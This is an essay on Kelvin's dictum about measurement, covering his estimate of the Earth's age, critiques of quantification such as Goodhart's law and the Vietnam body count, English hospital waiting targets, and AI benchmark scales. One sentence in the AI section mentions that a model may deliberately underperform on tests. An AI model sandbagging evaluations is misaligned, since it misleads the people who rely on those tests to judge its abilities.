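# Kelvin's dictum on measurement and the critiques of quantification

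## What Kelvin said in 1883 and how the sentence was used afterwards

William Thomson (1824–1907), the physicist who became Lord Kelvin in 1892, said in an 1883 lecture that a person who can measure a thing and express it in numbers knows something about it, and that knowledge without numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". The statement is known as Kelvin's dictum. Scientists, economists and managers have long quoted it as a reason to measure, and some writers on AI safety now do the same. Critics of quantification also quote it, usually as a statement of the attitude they oppose.

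Much of the dispute comes from confusing three claims: that a number gives knowledge, that knowledge without a number is poor, and that what has no number does not matter. Readers often attribute the third claim to Kelvin, but he did not make it.

### The lecture

Thomson gave his lecture "Electrical Units of Measurement" at the Institution of Civil Engineers in London on 3 May 1883. It was one of a series of six on the practical applications of electricity. The journal *Iron* published an extract, "The Applications of Electricity", on 8 June, and a clipping of it survives in the Menlo Park scrapbooks among Thomas Edison's papers.

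Today in Science History's *Measure … and express in numbers* reprints the dictum with the sentence before it, which people who quote the dictum tend to omit. In that sentence, Thomson said that in physical science "a first essential step" towards learning any subject is to find a way of reckoning in numbers and a practicable way of measuring some quality that belongs to the subject. He then said, as he "often" did, that if you can measure what you are discussing and express it in numbers, you "know something about it". If you cannot, he said, your knowledge is meagre and unsatisfactory. It "may be the beginning of knowledge", but you have scarcely "advanced to the stage of science, whatever the matter may be".

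Thomson did not make clear how widely he meant the dictum to apply. The opening sentence restricts it to physical science, and the lecture is about electrical units. But the closing words, "whatever the matter may be", suggest a wider scope, and "I often say" suggests a maxim that he did not keep for electricians. The narrow reading seems better, since "the matter" most naturally refers to the subjects of physical science he had just mentioned, but the wording does not settle it. On either reading, he claimed less than people suppose. He said that you know "something" about a thing when you can measure it and little, rather than nothing, when you cannot, and he did not address whether the thing is important.

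### From ranked minerals to the ohm

Thomson also set a strict standard for what counted as a measurement. Mineralogists rank stones by which scratches which. On the scale that Friedrich Mohs devised in 1812, talc is 1, topaz 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. To Thomson, numbers that only rank minerals were not yet a measure of hardness. A more advanced step is to find an effect that varies continuously, such as the deflection of a needle, and to read it in an arbitrary unit. The work is complete only when the unit rests on "something absolutely definite".

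The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the modern vocabulary for such distinctions in 1946. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, so a mineralogist could replace every Mohs number with its square without losing information. But comparisons of averages can change with the labels. If one pair of stones has hardness 1 and 9 and another has 5 and 6, the averages are 5 and 5.5, and the second pair looks harder. Squaring the labels changes the averages to 41 and 30.5, which makes the first pair look harder even though the stones are the same.

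On an *interval scale*, of which degrees Celsius are the usual example, equal steps mean equal differences. A reading *x* can be changed to *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This preserves comparisons of differences but not ratios of readings, so 20°C seems to be twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so only the size of the unit is open to choice (*x* becomes *ax*) and "twice as much" has a meaning. Length and absolute temperature, whose unit is now named after Kelvin, are both measured on ratio scales.

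Thomson's steps do not match these types exactly. The hardness numbers are ordinal, but even an arbitrary unit can give a ratio scale. A length measured in feet, for example, has a true zero no matter whose foot is the unit. Thomson also wanted a unit that anyone could reconstruct from its definition and connect with other physical quantities.

The ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, shows what he had in mind. Electricians had been comparing resistances with some particular length of wire or column of mercury. In 1861, at Thomson's urging, the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee, which defined the unit in terms of the units of length, mass and time. In this system, resistance comes out as a velocity. If a metal bar one centimetre long slides along two rails through a magnetic field of unit strength, with a wire joining the rails, the motion drives a current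 through the wire, and the current increases with the bar's speed. If the wire has all the resistance in the circuit, its resistance in centimetres per second is the speed at which the current reaches one unit. An ohm is a thousand million centimetres per second, or 10,000 kilometres per second. Instead of sliding a bar, the committee's experimenters spun a coil in the Earth's magnetic field and calculated the resistance from the deflection of a small magnet hung at the coil's centre.

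The committee then had to embody the unit in coils of wire that a workshop could use. Later determinations, including Lord Rayleigh's, showed that the British Association's unit was about 1.3 per cent too small. The discovery of this error is the best argument for the programme. If the ohm were defined as the resistance of a particular coil, that coil could not be wrong. Others could find the error with different apparatus, and say how large it was, only because the committee had defined the ohm independently of any coil. Where a measurement can be checked in this way, the first half of the dictum seems sound.

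### A precise number from a wrong model

Two decades before the lecture, Thomson had applied the same way of thinking to a harder problem, the age of the Earth. Lindley's biography *Degrees Kelvin* (2004) relates that Thomson showed in 1844 that a cooling Earth cannot have an unlimited past, and developed the argument in a Latin dissertation of 1846. He then put it aside because he had no data, but by 1862 he had some.

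Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, treated the planet as a solid body that was once at a uniform high temperature. Its surface then dropped at once to something like its present temperature and stayed there, and heat escaped from the interior by conduction alone. In such a body the outermost layer cools first, so that early on the temperature rises very steeply with depth. As the cooling works its way inwards the slope becomes gentler. The slope near the surface therefore serves as a clock. Joseph Fourier's theory of heat conduction gives its value after a time *t*:

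G = T / √(πκt), and therefore t = T² / (πκG²)

Here *T* is the difference between the initial temperature and the surface temperature, *G* is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ (kappa) is the diffusivity of the rock, or how readily a temperature change spreads through it. Thomson used 7,000°F for *T*, a usual figure for the melting point of rock. He used 400 square feet a year for κ, based on underground temperatures recorded at three places near Edinburgh, and 1°F per 50 feet for *G*, the commonly accepted rough mean.

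The sum is short. *T*/*G* is 7,000 × 50, or 350,000 feet, and its square is 122,500 million square feet. Dividing by π × 400, about 1,257 square feet a year, gives 97.5 million years. Thomson, who rounded √(πκ) to 35.4, printed 98,000,000. (The arbitrary zero of the Fahrenheit scale does no harm here: *T* is a difference between two temperatures, and the degrees cancel in *T*/*G*.)

Thomson treated the figure as uncertain. *T* and *G* are both squared, so modest changes in them affect the result considerably. A melting point of 10,000°F, which he thought extremely high, gives 200 million years. Observers had reported temperature gradients from one degree in 110 feet to one in 15. With his other inputs, these give ages of about 470 million and about 9 million years. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, he admitted that "we are very ignorant" of how great heat alters the properties of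 rock, and he settled on a range of 20 to 400 million years.

A second calculation seemed to support the first. Kelvin could find only one adequate source for the Sun's heat, which was slow contraction under its own gravity. According to Lindley, he calculated that this could have kept the Sun in roughly its present state for at least 20 million years, perhaps 100 million, but certainly not 500 million.

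In his 1897 address *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, Kelvin reported improved laboratory measurements showing that diabase, a typical basalt, melted at under 1,200°C rather than the 3,871°C (7,000°F) he had once assumed. That correction alone would cut an estimate of 100 million years to a little less than 10 million. The American geologist Clarence King, who also allowed for the effect of pressure on melting, had arrived at 24 million. Kelvin's own calculation gave a similar result, and he concluded that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 40 million years ago, "probably much nearer 20 than 40".

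The modern value for the Earth's age is about 4.5 billion years, roughly eleven times the top of Kelvin's 1862 range and more than a hundred times the top of his 1897 range. Thirty-five years of better data had narrowed his estimate but moved it further from the modern value.

The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter found in American Scientist (2007) that Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age still gives only 24 to 96 million years with today's best values. Adding radioactive heat, which was unknown in 1862 and is usually said to explain his error, hardly changes the answer. That heat is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick, and in 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume, so only the radioactive heat of that layer affects the result.

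John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the real mistake. He tried to persuade Kelvin in private and then published in *Nature* in 1895. Perry wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Lord Kelvin's arithmetic, so one had better look at his assumptions. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was rigid and had the same properties throughout. If heat instead moves much more easily in the deep interior than near the surface, for instance because the interior is partly fluid and churns, hot material keeps arriving at the underside of the cooled skin. The skin then stops thickening, and the temperature slope near the surface stays steep for a very long time. With a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly churning interior, the observed slopes fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

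Kelvin had a measurement to set against this. The tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle are as rigid as steel, which is true over the hours that a tide lasts. Perry replied that rock may be stiff for a day and still flow over a thousand million years. "I know that solid rock is not like cobbler's wax", he wrote, but the time is long and the forces are great. His mention of wax was pointed, because Kelvin liked to show visitors a slab of shoemaker's wax with corks beneath it and bullets on top; after a year the corks had risen through it and the bullets had sunk. In print, though, Kelvin took up a different part of the objection. Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* gives his answer, that there was no ground for thinking that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. He may well have been right about that, but it did not address the churning.

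Kelvin did know something, as the dictum requires: the temperature slope, the diffusivity of Edinburgh rock, and what follows from them if the Earth is a rigid conducting solid. The age he calculated depended on that assumption, and the precision of the result did not show whether the assumption was true. His range covered errors in the inputs but not the possibility that the model was wrong. Agreement with the Sun's estimated age did not rule out that possibility either, because the solar figure rested on a separate false assumption, that the Sun had no undiscovered source of energy.

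Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age can still be defended. In 1867 he asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay how much time geological history required. Ramsay could suggest no limit, and agreed to a thousand million years and then to ten thousand million. The Earth is older than the first figure but younger than the second, and Ramsay had no way to tell which was possible. American Scientist credits the long fight with Kelvin for much of geologists' progress towards accepting that the Earth has a finite age and that estimating it was part of their work. It also notes that their own estimates were often worse than his. Perry could find the faulty assumption because Kelvin had written his assumptions down.

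The 1897 address also comes closer than anything else in this dispute to the third claim, that the unmeasured does not matter. Thomas Huxley had said in 1869 that most geologists cared little whether the Earth was cooling. Kelvin replied that Huxley would have been quite right that geologists "should not trouble themselves about it" if science could offer no estimate between ten million and ten thousand million years. This is harsh advice about which questions are worth a scientist's time, but Kelvin was not calling the Earth's age unimportant. He wanted a number because he thought the age of the Earth was as vital to geology as the date of the battle of Hastings is to English history.

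### The Chicago inscription

The dictum reached the social sciences in a shortened form. In 1929, while the University of Chicago was planning its Social Science Research Building, the sociologist William Ogburn, a strong advocate of quantification, chaired the social science division's subcommittee on symbolism. In *Looking up*, an essay on the campus carvings, Leu holds Ogburn responsible for the words around a bay window facing 59th Street: "When you cannot measure, your knowledge is meager and unsatisfactory."

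Inscriptions have to be short, but these cuts all make the dictum harsher on unmeasured knowledge. The inscription omits the positive half of the dictum, the concession that unmeasured knowledge may be a beginning, and the reference to physical science. The last omission changes the claim itself, because the building is for sociologists and economists. Kelvin was speaking to engineers about electrical units. The inscription implies that what students of wages, families and votes know without numbers is poor, and Kelvin gave no argument for that in the 1883 lecture.

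Some of Ogburn's colleagues disliked the inscription. Leu reports that at a symposium in 1939 the economist Frank Knight proposed changing it to "If you cannot measure, measure anyhow". Another economist, Jacob Viner, suggested an addition: "If you can measure, your knowledge is still meager and unsatisfactory." Knight was joking about how people who believe that unmeasured knowledge is worthless will produce numbers whether or not the subject allows it, and the numbers will then pass for knowledge. Viner was disputing the first half of the dictum, which the inscription left out. Someone can have a good figure for something and still understand it very little, as Kelvin had a good figure for the temperature gradient but misunderstood the Earth beneath it.

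### Kuhn on what has to come before measurement

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, began his 1961 paper "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" with the Chicago inscription. He accepted that physics owes a great deal to numbers. But while Kelvin had called measurement a first essential step, Kuhn argued that fruitful measurement in physics usually comes late, after much qualitative work and with a good deal of theory already in place.

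*The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) describes one of Kuhn's examples, the chemistry of combining weights, or how much of one element joins with a given amount of another. At the start of the nineteenth century chemists had plenty of these figures, but they were complex and inconsistent. John Dalton's atomic theory then gave chemists a reason to expect simple proportions. With that expectation they could tell which instruments to adjust and which techniques to pursue, and the results began to agree. "Before Dalton's theory was announced," Kuhn wrote, "measurements did not give the same results."

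Kuhn saw the circularity, but argued that theory and experiment never agree exactly. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, takes its title from his joke law that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". A real pendulum, for example, hangs from a cord with weight, and air slows it. Scientists therefore work to a standard of "reasonable agreement", which differs from field to field. In spectroscopy it meant agreement in the first six or eight digits of a wavelength, while in the theory of stellar magnitudes agreement within a factor of ten was often enough. Kuhn wrote that quantitative facts "must be fought for and with". Most discrepancies disappear under closer scrutiny, but the few that persist after scientists have checked the apparatus and the approximations are valuable because they can show that the theory itself is in trouble. On this account,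 measurement is most useful once a theory is precise enough for a measurement to contradict it.

Kelvin's career fits Kuhn's order fairly well. A temperature reading from the bottom of a shaft had no bearing on the Earth's age until Fourier published his theory of heat in 1822 and the young Thomson worked out its consequence for the Earth in 1844. The ohm also depended on theory, since nobody could have expressed resistance as a velocity before physicists understood how a moving conductor generates a current. In 1862 Kelvin lacked a piece of qualitative knowledge, whether the Earth's interior flows, and more precise measurements could not help him until he had that right.

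Kuhn's examples come from physics and chemistry, so they do not prove that a young science should stop measuring, but they make the second half of the dictum hard to accept as it stands. Kelvin granted that knowledge without numbers may be a beginning. If Kuhn is right, this stage is often long, and the value of later measurements depends on it.

### A sentence Kelvin did not write

Two shorter sayings are also attributed to Kelvin. One is "If you cannot measure it, then it is not science", but Today in Science History points out that there is no record of him saying it in those few words. It is a crude summary, though not an absurd one, of what he did say about "the stage of science".

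The other is "If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it". It does not occur in the 1883 passage, and nobody seems to have traced it to anything else Kelvin wrote. The closest he came in that lecture was a remark that practical application is the "life and soul of science", which does not make measurement a condition of improvement. The saying is also about managing, whereas the 1883 passage is about knowing. As a general rule it is false, since Perry improved the model of the Earth's interior decades before anyone could calculate how the mantle flows. It appeals to people who run organisations and set targets, who have to reckon with the McNamara fallacy and Goodhart's law. The McNamara fallacy is to decide by what is easily measured and treat the rest as unimportant. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once somebody uses it for control.

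## Body counts, money targets and hospital waits: three critiques of metrics

### The McNamara fallacy and the body count

Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster, coined the term "McNamara fallacy" in a 1971 speech to sales executives in New York. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, was famous for managing by statistics. Yankelovich thought this method had real strengths, but he described four steps people take when they apply it too literally. First they measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Then they disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume it is not very important, which he called "blindness". Finally they say it does not exist, which he called "suicide".

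Yankelovich attacked the claim that what has no number does not matter. Kelvin could have agreed with him, but the second half of the dictum makes it easier to start ignoring what has no number. An official who thinks unmeasured knowledge is poor has a reason to leave it out of a decision, and may soon stop thinking about it. In early 1962 Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of indicators for the Vietnam War lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that he could not measure it.

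The best-known indicator of the Vietnam War was the body count, the number of enemy dead. In the Second World War, commanders could follow their progress on a map. In Normandy, for example, the Allies could count the troops ashore and the ground they had taken (Daddis 2009, *No Sure Victory*). South Vietnam had no front line, and holding ground no longer showed that anyone was winning. General William Westmoreland, the US commander, also had a strategic reason to count the dead. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, his superiors asked him to wear down the enemy as fast as it could put men into the field. A review in Small Wars Journal traces the body count to this idea of a "crossover point", after which US forces would be killing more soldiers than the enemy could replace. Commanders needed an estimate of enemy deaths to tell how near that point was.

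Superiors judged officers by figures that the officers themselves collected. Askonas (2017) points out in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months. Building support for the government in a district takes much longer, so the body count was the one result that a commander could reliably raise in time for a performance review. Some went on unnecessary missions or counted the same dead twice. The article *Vietnam War body count controversy* quotes a 1970 Army study in which junior officers described quotas and orders to recount until they had enough bodies. Askonas's worst example is Operation Speedy Express, in which the 9th Division, whose commander was later promoted, reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons. With almost fifteen bodies for every weapon, it is hard to believe that all the dead were fighters, even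 though guerrillas may carry weapons away.

Douglas Kinnard, a general who served two tours in Vietnam, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. "Well, brigade commanders aren't", the general replied, according to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013). In 1974 Kinnard, by then a political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Frank Jones's essay *Post-War Truth Telling* reports that 64 per cent of them, or about 110, replied anonymously. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American, a misleading way to estimate progress. One wrote that the false reporting was "a blot on the honor of the Army". The generals were criticising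 their own service, but they were looking back on a war that had gone badly, and their answers don't measure how large the inflation was.

Some historians think this familiar account puts the blame in the wrong place. Daddis, then a serving Army officer, calls it an inaccurate simplification to say that the Army just counted bodies. Askonas, who draws on Daddis's work, reports that headquarters took in over 180 metrics and that one system rated the security of individual hamlets. Headquarters staff lacked a strategy definite enough for them to tell which figures mattered most. Daddis titled one chapter "Measurements without Objectives", and Kinnard's survey gives him some support, since 68 per cent of the generals said the war's objectives were less clear than they might have been or needed rethinking.

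Askonas also argues that headquarters' body count was accurate to within 15 or 20 per cent, because the largest share of the deaths came from artillery and bombing, which the Army assessed more cautiously. If so, the worse error was in the other half of the crossover calculation. US commanders greatly underestimated how many losses North Vietnam would accept and how far it could limit them by avoiding battle. Kelvin had made a similar mistake about the Earth's age when he put reasonable measurements into a wrong model.

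The body count is a weaker example of the McNamara fallacy than it is reputed to be, because headquarters also tried to measure security and popular opinion. The fallacy better describes commanders in the field, who had little to gain from anything that would not show up in their next review.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a different criticism at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". This challenges the claim that a number gives knowledge, because a statistic may be informative while people only watch it and stop being informative when they try to use it for control. Kelvin did not have this problem, since the rocks near Edinburgh conducted heat in the same way however he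 used his figures.

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Many therefore looked for a monetary aggregate (a total of cash and bank deposits) that had kept a stable relationship with national income, and tried to control that instead. In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever aggregate a country had targeted. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

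Britain's own monetary targets came after the law, though writers often use them to illustrate it. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), who was a junior economist at the Bank at the time, dates the first published target to July 1976. The government soon settled on £M3, a broad measure of cash and sterling bank deposits. Under Margaret Thatcher, it raised the Bank's lending rate to a record 17 per cent in November 1979, and in April 1980 it published targets for several years ahead. Three months later it cut the rate, although £M3 was still growing faster than the target allowed. It stopped publishing monetary targets in 1987.

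In *Lawgiver returns* (1986), The Spectator called £M3 the prime example of Goodhart's law. It joked that the Chancellor's latest target was so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it, which would make the statistic reliable again.

Hotson's account suggests that £M3 is not such a good example of Goodhart's law. Officials had no usable statistical model of it even at the start, and according to a 1977 internal Bank note, economists could find no simple equation for the demand for M3. He describes the policy as "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies". If Hotson is right, there was little statistical regularity to collapse. Financial deregulation in the early 1980s then upset the forecasts further, and would probably have done so even without a target. The pattern Goodhart noticed across countries is better evidence for the law, though his account gives no figures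 for it.

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law about social indicators, such as crime rates and test scores. He wrote that the more people rely on such an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the work it was supposed to track. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but that when scores become the goal, they lose this value and the teaching gets worse.

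The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about audits of British universities. It is easy to remember, but it makes a stronger claim than Goodhart did. He described a tendency in statistical relationships, whereas Strathern's sentence, read literally, allows no exceptions, and that claim can be tested against evidence.

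### Four ways in which a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind these laws. In each, people use a measurable quantity, called a proxy, in place of a goal that nobody can observe directly.

The regressional mechanism needs no cheating and no change in anyone's behaviour. Suppose that a test score *S* is the sum of true quality *Q* and random noise *N*. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. Someone scores 4. Quality and noise have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the person's expected quality is 2. In general,

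E(Q | S = s) = s × V(Q) / (V(Q) + V(N))

where *V* stands for variance. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, a score of 4 implies an expected quality of only 1. An employer who hires the highest scorer is selecting for luck as well as for quality, and will usually be disappointed.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact measure. But anyone who knows the variances can correct for it by scaling the scores down, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome. The effect also doesn't change the ranking, since a score of 4 still implies higher expected quality than a score of 3.

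El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this reassurance depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, or how often very large errors occur. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare. If the errors have much longer tails than the quality being measured, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from exceptional quality, and selecting for ever higher scores stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In their strong form, pushing the measure further damages the goal.

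Extremal failure occurs when selecting on a metric leads to values so extreme that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Its readings will then be a poor guide to damage in the storms that matter most. Scaling all the readings by a constant does not help, because data from ordinary weather do not show where the error begins.

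Causal failure happens when someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not achieve the goal. A teacher who changes a pupil's grade has not taught the pupil anything. It can also happen to people acting in good faith. A company may put windmills where the wind has been strongest, but if it builds enough of them, they will slow the wind it measured.

The adversarial mechanism involves other people pursuing their own aims. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The inflation of the body count is another example, as is most of what goes wrong with targets in organisations. No statistical correction will fix this, but a manager can change what depends on the number or have somebody else collect it.

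### Muller on metric fixation

The historian Jerry Muller collected such cases in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He uses "metric fixation" for a set of beliefs that persist despite bad results: that standardised numerical comparisons can and should replace judgement based on experience, that publishing the numbers makes institutions accountable, and that the best way to motivate people is to tie money or reputation to their scores. Muller therefore objects mainly to the claim that knowledge without a number is poor. He thinks that an experienced teacher, doctor or officer often knows things that no standardised measure includes, and that organisations lose by ignoring that knowledge.

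One of his examples is a health authority publishing surgeons' death rates. A surgeon can lower the rate by operating better or by refusing the patients who are most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients, of whom ninety have a 2 per cent risk of dying in the operation and ten have a 20 per cent risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about four patients will die (1.8 + 2), a rate of 3.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the ten risky patients, the published rate falls by almost half, to 2 per cent. But if half of those ten then die because they didn't have the operation, about seven of the original hundred will die, three more than if the surgeon had operated on everyone.

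New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations around 1990. It adjusted them for how ill the patients were, which in principle removes surgeons' reason to refuse the sickest, but a surgeon may see risks that the formula leaves out or may not trust it. Death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell, and supporters of publication count that as a success, but rates can fall because surgeons improve or because their patients are healthier. To help separate these explanations, *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published such results, with those in states that did not. It found that surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients and that outcomes became worse, particularly for sicker patients.

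Muller thinks some metrics are worth having, and he ends the book with a checklist for identifying them. The checklist covers whether the things measured can react to being measured, as people can, how useful the information is, and what it costs to collect. He prefers measures that practitioners help to design and then use to find their own mistakes. Intensive care units in Michigan, for example, tracked catheter infections and greatly reduced them. He thinks rewards and penalties do most harm when they conflict with what professionals believe their work is for.

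### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government did nearly everything that Muller warns against. Patients in the National Health Service could wait more than 18 months for a non-emergency operation. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and lowered it in stages to six months by the end of 2005. It monitored hospitals monthly and published the results, under a regime that critics called "targets and terror". Managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful hospitals gained more freedom.

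Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt this regime, so *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used it as a comparison. The paper took data from 1997/98 to 2003/04, left out the transition year, and subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that a tenth of patients exceeded (the 90th percentile) fell by 55 days. An earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), had estimated that the regime cut the number of people waiting a year or more by close to 60 per cent.

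Much of the difference arose because waits lengthened in Scotland, so the result depends on the assumption that English waits would have lengthened too without the regime. Propper and colleagues note that Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the regime, showed trends similar to Scotland's.

They then looked for the harm that critics had predicted. Non-emergency admissions in England rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, and the number of patients joining the lists rose by 8 per cent, which suggests that hospitals did not shorten their lists by treating fewer people. They found no effect on emergency admissions or the length of hospital stays. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7 per cent, and deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points.

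Hospitals manipulated their lists to some extent. They could stop patients counting towards the target by suspending them as supposedly not ready for treatment, or by removing them altogether. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless it treated them within three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter, but it also suspended about 8 more and removed about 14 more. The researchers found no sign that this harmed patients' health, but they admit that their measures of quality are crude and cover only people whom hospitals treated, which excludes anyone who came off the list and never had the operation.

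The earlier studies also measure waiting only from when a specialist decides to admit the patient. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) describes a study by Marques and colleagues covering 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell sharply, but total waiting time in hospital care did not, because patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. The study shows that official figures can keep improving under a target after patients have stopped benefiting, but it does not overturn the earlier studies, because most of their data come from before 2006.

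There is good evidence that the targets worked in the earlier years, which counts against a literal reading of Strathern's sentence. Hospital waits differ from the body count and £M3 mainly because patients suffer from the wait itself. Enemy deaths mattered to US commanders as a sign that they were winning, and £M3 mattered to the Treasury as a way of controlling inflation and spending. A hospital manager who cared only about the figures could still help patients by shortening their waits.

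Hospital managers also had the means to meet the targets honestly. The government announced the targets years ahead and increased the health budget, so hospitals could reorganise and treat more people. An officer in Vietnam, by contrast, had at most a year to show results. Researchers could also check the hospitals' success against death records, which managers did not control.

Mild incentives do not explain the result. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales. The two had similar policies and resources until 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. The paper also found that the English regime reduced waiting times. Muller is right that penalties give people a reason to cheat, but in these hospitals they also gave managers a reason to treat more patients.

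## Benchmark scores as measurements of AI

### The dictum in AI safety

In *Evaluations*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, Grey and Segerie (2025) open their introduction to testing AI systems with Kelvin's dictum. Like most people who quote it, they leave out the sentence about physical science but keep the concession that knowledge without numbers may be a beginning. They announced a related review, *Safety by Measurement* (2025), with the motto "If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it", which they also credited to Kelvin.

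They argue for measurement on practical grounds rather than on Kelvin's authority. AI systems improve quickly, and people who wait to see what a system does in the world may learn of a dangerous ability too late. Testing is also more reliable than guessing. In late 2024 researchers built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that they expected to "resist AIs for several years", but within months OpenAI's o3 model solved 25.2 per cent of them. Some developers have also promised to hold a model back until it passes certain tests, such as tests of whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and they can't keep that promise without tests.

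Grey and Segerie write that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model may also underperform on purpose, or combine abilities that look harmless separately. They want more tests because they worry about what the existing ones miss, which is the opposite of the McNamara fallacy of treating whatever isn't measured as unimportant. Whether they could learn what they want to know from more tests depends on what kind of number a test score is.

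### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. It is a ratio scale when treated as a count of right answers, but people seldom care about the count itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who gets six answers out of ten on a maths test is not therefore 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets four.

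Benchmarks also wear out. Once all the best models score close to 100 per cent, the scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from item response theory, a way of comparing pupils who sat different exams. It rests on one formula:

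score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's steepness. The S-shaped logistic curve, σ (sigma), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all the values of *C*, *D* and α together from a table of scores. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

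Suppose α is 1. A model that scores 88 per cent lies 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88. One that scores 27 per cent lies 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. The two models therefore differ by 3 units.

Steepness matters because the same improvement can look large on one benchmark and small on another. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, but from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

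The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, beating the previous record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Because the index's zero is arbitrary, saying that Fable 5.2 is 16 per cent more capable than GPT-5 is meaningless. But if the index is an interval scale, Fable 5.2 is further ahead of GPT-5 (24 points) than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 points). Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" whether a model starts from 100 or 140.

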